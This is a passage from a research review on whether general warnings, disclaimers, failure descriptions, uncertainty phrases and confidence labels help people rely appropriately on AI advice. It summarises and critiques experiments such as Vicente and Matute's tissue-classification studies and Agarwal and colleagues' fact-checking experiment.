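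A larger trial of the same design would still not show whether the warning improved calibration. Because the cases supported both diagnoses, a student's decision to switch or stay was not clear evidence of over-reliance or under-reliance on ChatGPT. Even if the warning had cut switching to 5%, the students could have been judging ChatGPT's advice better or just resisting it more. Measuring calibration would have required some cases where ChatGPT was clearly right and others where it was clearly wrong.

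### Experiments in which a warning helped

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, used a task with right answers. Participants played clinicians and diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. They knew to go by whichever colour was more common, and had to pass a practice test first. They then classified 60 samples, each with a simulated AI's recommendation displayed above it.

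The AI misclassified 10 of the 60 samples, all with the same close mix of colours (40% dark and 60% light in the first experiment, the reverse in the other two). Participants could see these errors if they looked carefully. In a second phase, they classified 25 more samples without the AI, which showed whether they kept making the same mistake.

In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither. In the other two experiments, the warned groups read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased and make wrong recommendations. All groups in these two also read that AI can help reduce human error.

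| Experiment and group | People | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors where the AI was right | Later errors on the same type of sample, AI off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 1.6% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 1.2% | 13% |
| 1: no figure | 59 | 29% | 1.0% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 100 | 17% | 1.5% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 98 | 30% | 1.2% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 81 | 32% | 1.2% | 15% |
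| 3: no warning | 84 | 35% | 0.8% | 24% |
| 3: general warning, no AI at any point | 78 | 4% | 3.0% | 6% |

*For the last group, the columns show errors on the same samples without any advice. The "AI was right" column averages rounded figures for five types of sample, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.*

In the second experiment, the general warning cut errors on the misleading samples from about 30% to 17%, and the overall difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.005). The third experiment used the same wording and recruited through the same website, but the warned group made almost as many errors as the unwarned group while the AI was on. Roughly pooling the two experiments gives a reduction of about 8 percentage points, from 32% to 24%.

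The evidence that warnings stop people from learning the AI's mistakes is also mixed. In the third experiment, once the AI was turned off, the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never had its help, while the unwarned group still did. Vicente and Matute take this as a benefit of the warning, but it is only weak evidence of one, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. The first two experiments included new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. On these, people who had read a warning leaned towards the AI's mistaken pattern about as much as people who had not.

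### Did people also reject good advice?

Acceptance of correct advice hardly fell. Every group that had the AI's help agreed with it at least 98% of the time when it was right, and Vicente and Matute found no differences between the groups in the first experiment.

High agreement with the AI's correct recommendations does not show that people were still relying on it. The task was so easy that someone who ignored the AI would still have agreed with most of those recommendations by looking at the cells.

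A slightly better test comes from the third experiment's samples that were 40% dark and 60% light, which the AI always classified correctly. People without the AI misclassified 13% of these samples. People with the AI misclassified 3% without a warning and 5% with one, a difference that chance could easily explain. The warned group therefore kept most of the benefit of good advice. This result favours the general warning, but it comes from ten samples per person in one simple task.

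The task was also easy enough for people that relying less on the AI was likely to improve their accuracy, even if they cut their reliance by the same amount on every sample. In the third experiment, people working alone were right on about 97% of the 60 samples, while the AI was right on 83%. People with the AI made about twice as many errors as people without it, whether or not they had read the warning. The experiments cannot show what the same warning would do with a system that usually outperforms its users.

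### "20% wrong" and "80% correct"

The two accuracy statements in the first experiment were equivalent, but people who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors on the misleading samples than people who read "80% correct". Psychologists call this a framing effect. For example, people rate a medical treatment as more effective if they read that it has a 50% success rate than if they read about a 50% failure rate.

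Vicente and Matute's data only weakly support their conclusion that developers should emphasise the risk of error. In the second half of the AI-assisted phase, of the two groups given a figure, only the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the group given none. But the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly from each other, and that is the comparison that tests the framing. The evidence that the figures had any effect was also fragile, because the overall difference between the three groups during the AI-assisted phase was no longer significant (p = 0.068) when the researchers took account of which colour signalled disease.

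Earlier studies disagree too. As Vicente and Matute recount, Lacson and colleagues found in 2005 that framing changed how people used an automated aid for spotting letters. Kim and Song found that people accepted less of an AI's advice after reading either figure than after reading none, with no difference between the two framings. Negative wording may well be better, and it takes no extra effort to use, but a developer should not expect much from it alone.

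The figures may have encouraged people to look at each sample more carefully, as Vicente and Matute suggest. They do not seem to have worked by making people's estimates of the AI's error rate more accurate. The true rate was 16.7%, which the researchers rounded to 20% for the participants. Afterwards, the group given no figure guessed 22%, the "20% wrong" group 27% and the "80% correct" group 35%. The group given no figure was the closest but had followed the most bad advice, so knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong did not help people recognise its mistakes.

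### Why the experiments disagree

The most important difference between the two studies is probably how easily people could check the AI, since a warning to check is of little use to someone who can't. In the tissue task, a participant who doubted the AI could look at the cells again and see the answer, whereas a medical student who doubted ChatGPT could only reread an ambiguous case. ChatGPT also explained its feedback, while the simulated AI gave only a label.

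The studies also differed in when people saw the advice. The medical students chose a diagnosis first, so switching to the advice meant admitting they had been wrong. In the tissue task, people saw the recommendation with the sample, so they could adopt it without forming their own view. A warning may have more overreliance to prevent when people see the advice before they decide.

The effect of a warning may also depend on how much people relied on the AI to begin with, as the idea of a behavioural floor implies. Without a warning, the medical students switched to ChatGPT's diagnosis 15% of the time, while participants in the tissue task went along with the AI's errors about 30% of the time. But starting reliance cannot be the whole explanation, because it was highest in the third tissue experiment, at 35%, and there the warning barely helped while the AI was on. The second and third experiments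 used identical warnings, so chance probably accounts for some of the difference between their results.

Telling people more about an AI's weaknesses does not always stop them from following its bad advice either. Vicente and Matute describe an experiment by Vered and colleagues in which participants still followed an AI's wrong recommendations after learning about its limitations and possible sources of error, and that they could contradict it.

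### A disclaimer in every reply

A line under the text box is easy to overlook, so a developer might put the warning inside the answer. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tried this in a Canadian university database course in early 2024. They gave 199 students access to a tutor built on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. For some students, chosen at random, the researchers instructed the tutor to end each reply with a reminder such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

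Students answered a hard multiple-choice question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. The tutor often misled them. On average, their scores fell by 0.10 on a question worth one mark, although they became more confident in their answers. Scores fell by 0.05 among students who saw the reminders and by 0.14 among those who didn't (p = 0.06). Students who saw the reminders also changed slightly fewer answer options (1.04 compared with 1.26), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their messages were longer (about 26 words compared with 22), perhaps because they gave the tutor more detail or questioned it more.

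Bo and colleagues recommend such disclaimers as a low-effort way to reduce over-reliance. The results give some support to this, but they have the same weakness as those of the tissue experiments, because a student who ignored the tutor on this question would on average have done better. The experiment therefore does not show whether students who saw the reminders would also have rejected good help.

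Some students had little interest in checking answers. They asked for guaranteed reliability or for citations that would make answers easier to verify, and one wanted an assurance that any mistakes would be "on [LLM Tutor] and not on me". A general warning instead leaves the user responsible for finding errors.

A later experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, *To rely or not to rely?* (2025), comes closer to testing calibration. As Blanchard and colleagues summarise it, 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images with a language model's advice. The experiment compared a persistent disclaimer with two other measures, highlighting words the model was unsure of and giving advice that only implied the answer. Each measure reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident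 after relying on the model badly. The effects on reliance are what one would expect if a warning makes people less willing to follow advice in general without helping them judge when to follow it.

### Doubting an answer and checking it

A warning can fail at several points between being shown and affecting a decision. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish three things that researchers often conflate. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, which doesn't always reveal the error. They define reliance as whether the answer affects the decision. People can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or reject it without checking it.

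Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing and colleagues, 2025), in which one message aimed to discredit AI as a source before people read AI-generated misinformation. The message lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of the false claims they read. This may be partly because people can easily believe that AI is unreliable and still find a specific statement convincing, especially if it is fluent and nothing about it looks wrong. Measuring only trust would have made the message look effective.

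Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. This is a reasonable reading, but only three of the 18 studies they compare tested a general warning or disclaimer: those by Kıyak and colleagues, by Spearing and colleagues, and by Bo, Wan and Anderson. The review does not include the tissue experiments, which contain some of the best results for general warnings. It also classes all three studies as measuring reliance but not verification. If a warning had no effect, we therefore can't tell whether people ignored it, doubted the answer but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

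These possibilities call for different remedies. A more prominent warning could help people who never noticed the first one. People who doubt an answer but don't check it may need a link to the source, and people who check but miss the error may need to know what kind of error to look for. Blanchard and colleagues found limited but more promising evidence for telling people where an AI tends to fail.

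Organisations that post a disclaimer often advertise the same system as reliable, and Blanchard and colleagues point out that this marketing may suppress the doubt the disclaimer is meant to raise.

### Do people stop noticing the warning?

People often stop paying attention to a warning they see repeatedly. Computer users learn to click past security messages, and doctors routinely override alerts in prescribing software. These warnings aren't about AI errors, and they interrupt the user, which a disclaimer under a text box does not. If anything, a disclaimer that never moves or changes should be easier to ignore.

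The AI experiments provide little evidence on whether people tire of repeated warnings. Bo and colleagues suggest that disclaimers may become less effective over time, but their study covered a single assignment and did not test this. In the tissue task, participants read one message at the start and then worked for about 15 minutes, so researchers could see only whether the effect of that message faded. In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" group stayed cautious throughout the AI-assisted phase, while the group with no figure followed more and more bad advice. In the second, the benefit of the general warning did not change significantly during the task. In the third, both groups that had the AI's help, including the warned one, made more errors in the second half of the AI-assisted phase than in the first.

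Familiarity could also help explain the result of the medical students' trial. Many of the students had probably seen ChatGPT's warning many times before the trial. If so, the group without the warning already knew its content, and the trial measured only the effect of showing it once more.

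## Does it help to say where, why or when an AI is likely to fail?

Specific disclosures sometimes help people catch an AI's errors, but often don't. In the main experiment that told people which inputs an AI handled badly, there was a clear increase in the errors they caught in only one of six groups of inputs. Explaining why an automated aid might err made people trust it more, even when it didn't deserve their trust. Showing how confident an AI is in each answer strongly affects which answers people accept, so it helps only to the extent that the more confident answers are more often correct.

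Some of these experiments used language models from 2023 and 2024, and others used simulated systems whose errors the researchers chose. The error rates are therefore weak evidence of how often current AI makes mistakes, but people's reactions to the disclosures have probably changed less.

### Telling people where an AI fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested descriptions of an AI's failures on 225 online workers. Some judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, some sorted satellite images into ten types of scene, and some identified ten species of bird. In each task, a third of the participants worked alone, and a third saw an AI's answers and were told that it was 90% accurate. The last third also saw a short description whenever an item belonged to one of two groups that the AI handled badly. Typically, they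 were told that the AI was 20% accurate for that type of item.

Each person judged 30 items. The simulated AI was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary items, 40% of the five items from one weak group and 20% of the five from the other, so its real accuracy was 73%.

| Task | Weak groups | Accuracy with AI and descriptions, compared with people alone | Effect of the descriptions on the weak groups |
|---|---|---|---|
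| Hotel reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | About 14 points higher (95% interval 6 to 22) | None found |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | None found |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | About 8 points higher (0 to 16) | Better on woodpeckers only |

The gains in the third column come from the AI and the descriptions together. Comparing the two groups that had the AI isolates the effect of the descriptions, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any of the three tasks. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

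In the woodpecker task, describing the AI's failure worked as intended. People working alone could tell the two species apart fairly well. People who saw only the AI's answers did significantly worse because they accepted its mistakes. Those who also read that the AI confused the two species did about as well as people working alone.

In the review task, people knew that the AI was usually wrong about certain reviews but could not tell which reviews were genuine. Cabrera and colleagues think the descriptions did not give them enough to act on. But people could have reversed the AI's answer whenever they read "20% accurate". Because each review was either genuine or fake, they would then have been right 80% of the time on those reviews. They either did not see this or were unwilling to do it. A developer who knew about such a weakness could reverse the answers in the software.

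The descriptions failed to help in the satellite task for a different reason. People were right about 90% of the time on their own and noticed the AI's errors unaided.

There was no sign that the descriptions made people too cautious elsewhere. On the 20 ordinary reviews, people with the descriptions scored roughly 20 points higher than people working alone, and people with only the AI's answers scored roughly 13 points higher. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that the descriptions made people rely more on the AI where it was good, perhaps because its errors now looked predictable. That is possible, but they report no significant difference between the two groups that had the AI. Ratings of trust, helpfulness and willingness to use the AI again did not change significantly either.

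After the antidepressant warnings, by contrast, prescribing also fell among adults. One likely reason for the difference is that each description in this experiment appeared on the screen beside the item it applied to, so participants never had to remember the weakness or work out whether it applied. A nurse who has read in a manual that a triage tool performs poorly on infants has to at least remember this, and many doctors could not recall the details of drug warnings. A description in a manual would probably help less than the ones in this experiment, and might do more harm.

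People may also need practice to use a failure description. In the review task, people with the descriptions began at about the same accuracy as people with only the AI's answers, then improved by about 0.6 percentage points with each review. A test with only a few reviews might have found no benefit.

### Telling people why an AI fails

A developer can also explain why a system makes errors. The best-known evidence that this changes behaviour long predates language models. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies in which people viewed slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US army base, and judged whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own verdict.

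Participants first assumed that the aid was reliable. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. Those who had been told trusted the aid more and relied on it more, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

An explanation like this should reduce under-reliance on a reliable aid, because people stop rejecting good advice after seeing one mistake. It should also increase over-reliance on an unreliable aid. Suppose an explanation leads someone who is right 80% of the time to hand over 30 more decisions to an aid. They can expect three more right answers if the aid is right 90% of the time, but six fewer if it is right 60% of the time.

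Describing a flaw makes people trust a system more, possibly because they expect machines to be nearly perfect and so take an unexplained error as a sign that the machine is broken. They are especially likely to do this when the error is on a case that a person would find easy. An explanation makes the same error look like a normal quirk of a working system.

An explanation can also make a problem seem confined to certain cases. Someone who reads that an aid sometimes mistakes shadows for people may conclude that it is dependable whenever there are no shadows. But they haven't learned whether the aid makes this mistake on one slide in a hundred or on forty, or whether it makes other mistakes.

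Explaining why an AI fails is most useful when the user can see the cause. For example, someone who knows that background noise causes errors in a transcription tool can check the transcript of a noisy meeting more carefully. An explanation that errors come from gaps in the training data mostly offers reassurance, since users have no way of knowing which answers those gaps affect. A developer who gives a reason should also give the error rate and a sign that the user can look for.

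It is unclear how far the 2003 result applies to today's chatbots. Many users have already seen chatbots make mistakes, so they may be less surprised by an error and need an explanation less. However, an experiment with medical questions found that people still look for reasons when a system seems unsure.

### Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..."

That experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One of the four groups had no AI, and the other three saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023 and lightly edited them. They chose the questions so that four of the AI's answers were right and four were wrong. Everyone could use other sources.

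Of the three groups with the AI, one saw answers with no expression of uncertainty. In the second, half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". In the third, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like...". The researchers chose at random which answers carried a phrase, so its presence was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

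| Group and type of answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers only | 67.0% | 11.5% | 63.9% |
| First-person group, answers without a phrase | 56.4% | 7.8% | 73.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a phrase | 48.0% | 10.8% | 75.7% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a phrase | 67.2% | 5.2% | 69.4% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a phrase | 52.0% | 16.9% | 70.3% |
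| No AI | 35.3% | 22.1% | 74.2% |

*In the last row, the first two figures are how often people reached the AI's wrong answer, or missed its right one, without seeing it. All figures are estimates from statistical models, and the final accuracy comes from separate models, so it does not exactly match the other columns.*

Overall, people in the first-person group agreed with the AI less often than people who saw plain answers (74.8% compared with 80.9%) and were right more often (72.8% compared with 63.9%). Both differences were statistically significant. The impersonal phrases had weaker effects overall, which could have been due to chance.

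People who saw a phrase rejected more wrong answers, but also more right ones. With first-person phrases, acceptance of wrong answers fell by 8.4 points and rejection of right answers rose by 3.0. With impersonal phrases, the changes were 15.2 and 11.7 points. This breakdown was exploratory, so these figures are less certain than the overall results.

Final accuracy rose partly because the AI was right on only half of the questions, while people without it were right on about 74%. Almost anything that made people rely less on the AI was therefore likely to help, as in the tissue experiments on general warnings.

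A rough calculation shows how the result might change with a better system. Let *a* be the share of the AI's answers that are right. If people reacted to the first-person phrases as they did in this experiment, adding them at random would change accuracy by:

change in percentage points = 8.4 × (1 − *a*) − 3.0 × *a*

Putting the first-person phrase on every answer reduces the number of right answers people end up with once the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. For the impersonal phrases, the threshold is about 57%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would end up with about 1.9 fewer right answers per hundred if every answer carried the first-person phrase. If the phrase instead appeared on 60% of that AI's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, they would end up with about 0.2 more per hundred. Even a fairly good signal helps little if nearly half of the people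 who see it still accept the wrong answer.

The phrases encouraged some checking. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet for 34% of the answers with a phrase and 23% of those without one. They were also less likely to say they had based their final answer on the AI's. However, this group was less willing to use the system in future than people who saw only plain answers.

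Kim and colleagues asked participants why the system expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 who had seen the phrases, 102 thought it could not answer the question properly, for example because it had found conflicting sources. A few thought the phrases were there to avoid liability or to make the system seem more human, and people who believe that have little reason to check the answer.

Bo, Wan and Anderson highlighted the words a model was unsure of, which also reduced over-reliance in some conditions but did not generally improve appropriate reliance. People seem to find it easier to become more cautious than to get better at judging when to rely on a model.

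### Confidence labels that are right or wrong

A confidence signal is well calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of answers marked "80% likely" are correct. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) examined the effects of well calibrated and poorly calibrated labels. In their study, 184 people attempted 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After choosing an answer, each person saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own.

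The AI was right on ten of the 20 puzzles. In an earlier pilot, people working alone got about 26% right. The AI's confidence label matched its accuracy on eight puzzles (high for a right answer or low for a wrong one), was the wrong way round on seven, and was medium on the other five.

| | Label fitted the answer | Label was the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after seeing the AI's answer | +20 points | +2 points |
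| People who started right and ended wrong after wrong advice | About 1 in 8 | About 1 in 3 |
| People who started wrong and stayed wrong after right advice | About 1 in 3 | More than 4 in 5 |

*The last two rows are approximate conversions of the published bias scores.*

Misleading high-confidence labels led people to give up right answers for wrong ones. Misleading low-confidence labels had an especially large effect, leading people to ignore advice that would have corrected them.

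The 20-point gain compares people's final answers with the answers they gave before seeing any advice, so it does not measure the benefit of adding labels. Some of the gain may come from the advice itself, because nobody saw the AI's answers without labels. The two columns also cover different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that differences in difficulty or learning may have affected the results.

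Describing these as tests of a well-calibrated and a badly calibrated system is also a problem, because everyone saw both kinds of label, mixed together, from the same AI. Only 8 of its 15 high and low labels fitted the answer, which is barely better than chance. People followed the labels anyway, and did well on the puzzles where they happened to be right. This is good evidence that people act on confidence labels, but it doesn't show how they would treat a system whose labels were consistently good or bad. With enough feedback, they might learn to ignore the bad ones.

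User ratings would be a poor way to judge whether confidence labels are accurate. On a four-point scale, people rated the usefulness of high-confidence advice at 2.48 and low-confidence advice at 1.87. Whether the label fitted the answer made much less difference (2.21 when it did, 2.09 when it didn't). A developer trying to please users might therefore make the system sound more confident instead of making its labels more accurate.

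### Accurate probabilities and overconfident people

Even a well-calibrated signal helps only if people give it enough weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on this. In its first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Beside each statement was a probability that it was true, produced by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time of the experiment in 2024. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to be well calibrated, and they explained this to participants, checked that they understood, and paid them for accuracy.

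People were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have reached by always following the AI. But they did worse than the AI when the probability it gave was below about 33% or above about 69%, and better in between. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, so that following it amounted to guessing, people were right 62% of the time.

In a second stage, the researchers tried several ways of showing the information to new participants. One was a signal with only three possible values, each an average over a range of the AI's probabilities.

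| Probability shown that the statement is true | People without the AI | People who saw the signal | Always following the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 61% right | 73% right | 76% right |
| 57% | 64% right | About 64% right (forecast) | 57% right |
| 81% | 74% right | 78% right | 81% right |

The signal helped most with statements that the AI rated as probably false. It made almost no difference for those rated as uncertain, where people did best by using their own judgement. For statements rated as probably true or probably false, people would have been right about three percentage points more often if they had simply followed the signal.

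Across all the statements, people who saw the AI's exact probabilities were right 72.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for people without the AI. People who saw the three-value signal did just as well, at 72.5%. This suggests that a confidence signal does not need to be very precise, but participants saw the three values as numbers, so the result may not apply to words or colours.

People underweighted the AI in the fact-checking experiment, but with the medical questions they accepted too many wrong answers. The kind of information they saw may explain the difference. The medical answers were fluent paragraphs with sources, but half were wrong, and the phrases didn't indicate which ones. In the fact-checking experiment, people saw only a number, which was a good guide to the truth, so ignoring it led to more mistakes.

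People seem to have given the AI's probabilities too little weight because they overrated their own information, not because they distrusted the AI. Agarwal and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the two, and found that people responded to the AI about as strongly as they should have but were far too confident in what they had found out themselves. For example, 29% of the statements that participants rated as certainly false were true. They made these mistakes even though they saw the correct answer after each statement.

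If this is right, telling people more about an AI's accuracy would not solve the problem, because they also need to know how accurate they are themselves. The conclusion depends on several assumptions about how people combine information. Earlier work by Agarwal and others found instead that people put too little weight on the AI, so the result may depend on the task.

People also made less effort when the AI's probability was close to 0% or 100%. They spent about 40% less time on a statement with a probability of 100% than on one with a probability of 50%. This is partly sensible, as there is less to gain from checking an answer that is almost certainly right. People who saw the probabilities used outside sources for 63% of all statements, compared with 69% for people who didn't. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort lowered accuracy only slightly. The effect could be larger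 if the AI were overconfident, because people would then make less effort to check answers that were more likely to be wrong than the AI's probabilities suggested.

### What has to be true for a specific disclosure to work

These disclosures can prevent errors only if someone knows about the failure, the user can recognize the cases it affects, and the user has a better option in those cases.

The example of 100 tasks from the start of the report, where giving up the AI on all the weak tasks added 7 right answers and giving it up on all the strong ones cost 16, shows how these conditions interact. Let *k* be the share of the weak tasks that the developer knows about and describes. Let *d* be the share of the described tasks that users recognise and handle themselves, and let *f* be the share of strong tasks that they mistake for weak ones. Then:

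change in right answers = 7 × *k* × *d* − 16 × *f*

If the developer describes every weak task, and users recognise 80% of them but mistake 10% of the strong tasks for weak ones, users gain 4 right answers. If the developer knows about only half of the weak tasks, the gain falls to 1.2. If users also recognise only half of the described tasks and mistake 15% of the strong ones, they get slightly fewer right answers than with no disclosure.

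In the experiment with birds and hotel reviews, *k* was effectively 1 because the researchers had created the failures themselves. Developers have to find failures by testing the system on many kinds of input, and they will miss some. Users could then assume the AI is reliable where no failure is described, much as doctors seem to have done with tramadol when only codeine carried a warning.

Users can easily tell whether a description of an AI's likely failures applies to their case if it refers to something visible, such as a review's length. This is harder if they need the answer to know whether the description applies. For example, an AI may confuse two species of woodpecker, but a birdwatcher can't know that a photograph shows one of them without already having narrowed it down to those two. Sometimes the AI's own answer indicates that the description applies, so a developer can attach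 the description to the answers it affects.

With a per-answer confidence signal, the developer's software has to recognise when the AI is likely to fail, so the user doesn't have to. The values of *d* and *f* then depend on how many wrong and right answers the software marks as doubtful, as well as on how people respond. This is an advantage if the signal is good, but users may have no way of finding out if it isn't, whereas they can judge for themselves whether a review has too many exclamation marks.

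An explanation of why a system fails has to meet the same conditions, and it also risks reassuring people about cases it doesn't cover.

Finally, disclosure helps only if users can do better than the AI where it is weak and would otherwise miss its errors. If users and the AI were equally good at the weak tasks, the 7 in the formula would be zero, and even a perfectly understood disclosure would add nothing. The descriptions of satellite images made no difference because people already noticed the errors without them.

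This last condition is becoming harder to meet as models improve. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o as the fact-checker. The best arrangement would still leave some statements to people, but far fewer than with GPT-4o, and it would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. On a task like that, telling ordinary users where the AI is weak can do little good unless they can turn to something better than their own judgement.

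## Does doubt about one AI task spread to others, and what do people use instead?

Doubt about an AI's work on one task seems to spread to its other tasks, but in weaker form. In the most direct experiment, people who ended one task with a ten-point lower estimate of the AI's accuracy began the next with an estimate three to four points lower. People also generalise from one AI system to others, though most of the evidence comes from their opinions about imagined systems. Researchers know much less about what people use instead of an AI they distrust. In a simulated market, accuracy labels led people to use better AI systems instead of bad ones. But even people who could identify an excellent system made about two-fifths of their decisions themselves, and did worse as a result.

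### From one task to the next

People use the same chatbot to edit essays, plan trips and answer questions about photographs, and it may be much better at some than others. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 US adults a simulated assistant for three such tasks. It was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Everyone did all three tasks in a random order, with ten items in each. For each item, people either answered themselves or let the AI answer, without seeing its answer first. They then saw the correct answer and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time.

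People also gave an estimate before the first item of each task, when they had not yet seen the AI attempt it. The researchers modelled this starting belief roughly as:

starting belief on the new task = *b* × final belief on the previous task + allowances for the task, its position and the person

*b* would be 0 if people reset their beliefs completely between tasks and 1 if they carried them over in full. The estimate was 0.30, with a standard error of 0.04. A simpler model that didn't account for differences between people gave 0.43.

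Some of this apparent carry-over could reflect personality, since someone who is optimistic about machines will give high estimates for every task. But personality cannot explain all of it, because the order of the tasks was random and the AI's actual accuracy on one task predicted people's starting beliefs about the next when the researchers left earlier beliefs out of the model. When they included those beliefs, actual accuracy made no further difference, so people seem to have carried over their impression of the AI.

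Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational benchmark and any carry-over as a bias. This is stricter than Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, which would have a person ignore the AI's grammar when judging its travel planning only if they think the two skills are unrelated. Participants did not know how the researchers had set the accuracy of each task, and they could reasonably have expected a good assistant to be good at several things. The carry-over did mislead them in this experiment, because the AI was bound to do better on the task after its worst one and worse on the task after its best one.

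People handed the AI more decisions if they thought it was more accurate, and fewer if they were more confident in themselves.

### What this could mean for a disclosure

Participants in this experiment formed their beliefs by watching the AI succeed and fail, not by reading a disclosure of its limitations, so applying the result to disclosures is an extrapolation. If a disclosure lowered a user's estimate of an AI's accuracy on one task from 90% to 50%, the same rate of carry-over would lower their starting estimate for the next task by 12 to 17 percentage points.

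In the earlier example of 100 tasks, the disclosure led to 7 more right answers on the weak tasks and possibly 16 fewer on the strong ones. Suppose the disclosure has its full effect on the weak tasks, and reliance on the AI for the strong tasks falls 30% to 43% as much as it does for the weak ones.

| Carry-over to the strong tasks | Gain on weak tasks | Loss on strong tasks | Net change in right answers |
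|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0 | +7 |
| 30% | 7 | 4.8 | +2.2 |
| 43% | 7 | 6.9 | +0.1 |

On these assumptions, carry-over would cancel between two-thirds and nearly all of the benefit. The real loss could be smaller, because a disclosure can state which task it concerns, whereas someone who watches an AI fail has to guess how far the problem extends. In the experiment with hotel reviews, satellite images and birds, people who read descriptions of the AI's weak spots showed no sign of extra caution elsewhere. Users would also see the AI doing well on its strong tasks, although Biswas and colleagues found that people revise their beliefs slowly.

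The loss of reliance could also be larger, because people may give a disclosure more weight than a few mistakes. The antidepressant warnings reduced prescribing to adults even though the boxed warning covered only young people.

Trust also carries over from one task to another. A user who has watched an AI answer picture questions almost perfectly will probably trust it too much on grammar, and a disclosure about grammar could correct this. Whether it is harmful for doubt to spread to another task depends on how accurate the AI is at that task and whether users already trusted it too much there.

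### Errors on easy tasks

Failing at a task people find easy may damage an AI's reputation more than failing at a hard one. People tend to assume that whatever is hard for a person is hard for a machine, so if they are told that an AI can't count the letters in a word, they might also doubt its summaries of long reports, even though it can summarise them.

Earlier evidence supported this concern. The abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) describes laboratory experiments in which people inferred too much from an AI's failures on tasks humans find easy and from its successes on tasks humans find hard. As a result, they could reject an AI that performed well overall.

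A more recent experiment found no clear effect of this kind on use. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written requests. Each person saw one, three or five failures, which were on the simplest diagrams for half of the participants and on the most complex for the other half. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. Under the rules, they did best by bidding what they thought this chance was worth.

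More failures led to lower bids, which averaged $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People who had seen failures on easy diagrams bid $0.23 on average and those who had seen failures on hard ones bid $0.25, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This null result does not rule out an effect that matters. The estimated difference was about one cent, with a standard error of one cent, so the true difference could be two or three cents, which is about how much two extra failures lowered bids. Compared with the others, people who had seen failures on easy diagrams also became slightly less positive about how much AI helps them in general, and this difference was statistically significant.

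The experiment also made the pattern of failures easy to notice, because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty and everyone saw a summary of the results before bidding. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI with odd strengths and weaknesses as long as they can predict them. If so, a failure description could limit the spread of doubt by making the pattern clear. The experiment did not test this, because no group saw failures without a clear pattern.

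Bids fell by only $0.06 between one failure and five, while the tool's value fell by $0.20. A tool that works 90% of the time is worth $0.45 for each $0.50 reward, and one that works half the time is worth $0.25. People's doubts about their own skill may explain part of the gap, since they had to write the requests themselves when they used the tool.

### From one AI system to another

A disclosure about one company's AI might reduce people's trust in other companies' systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people on how readers generalise from failures in government services. In one, people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half were told that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), whether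 another algorithm, or another person, would make wrong calculations in Kentucky. The other experiments used similar stories.

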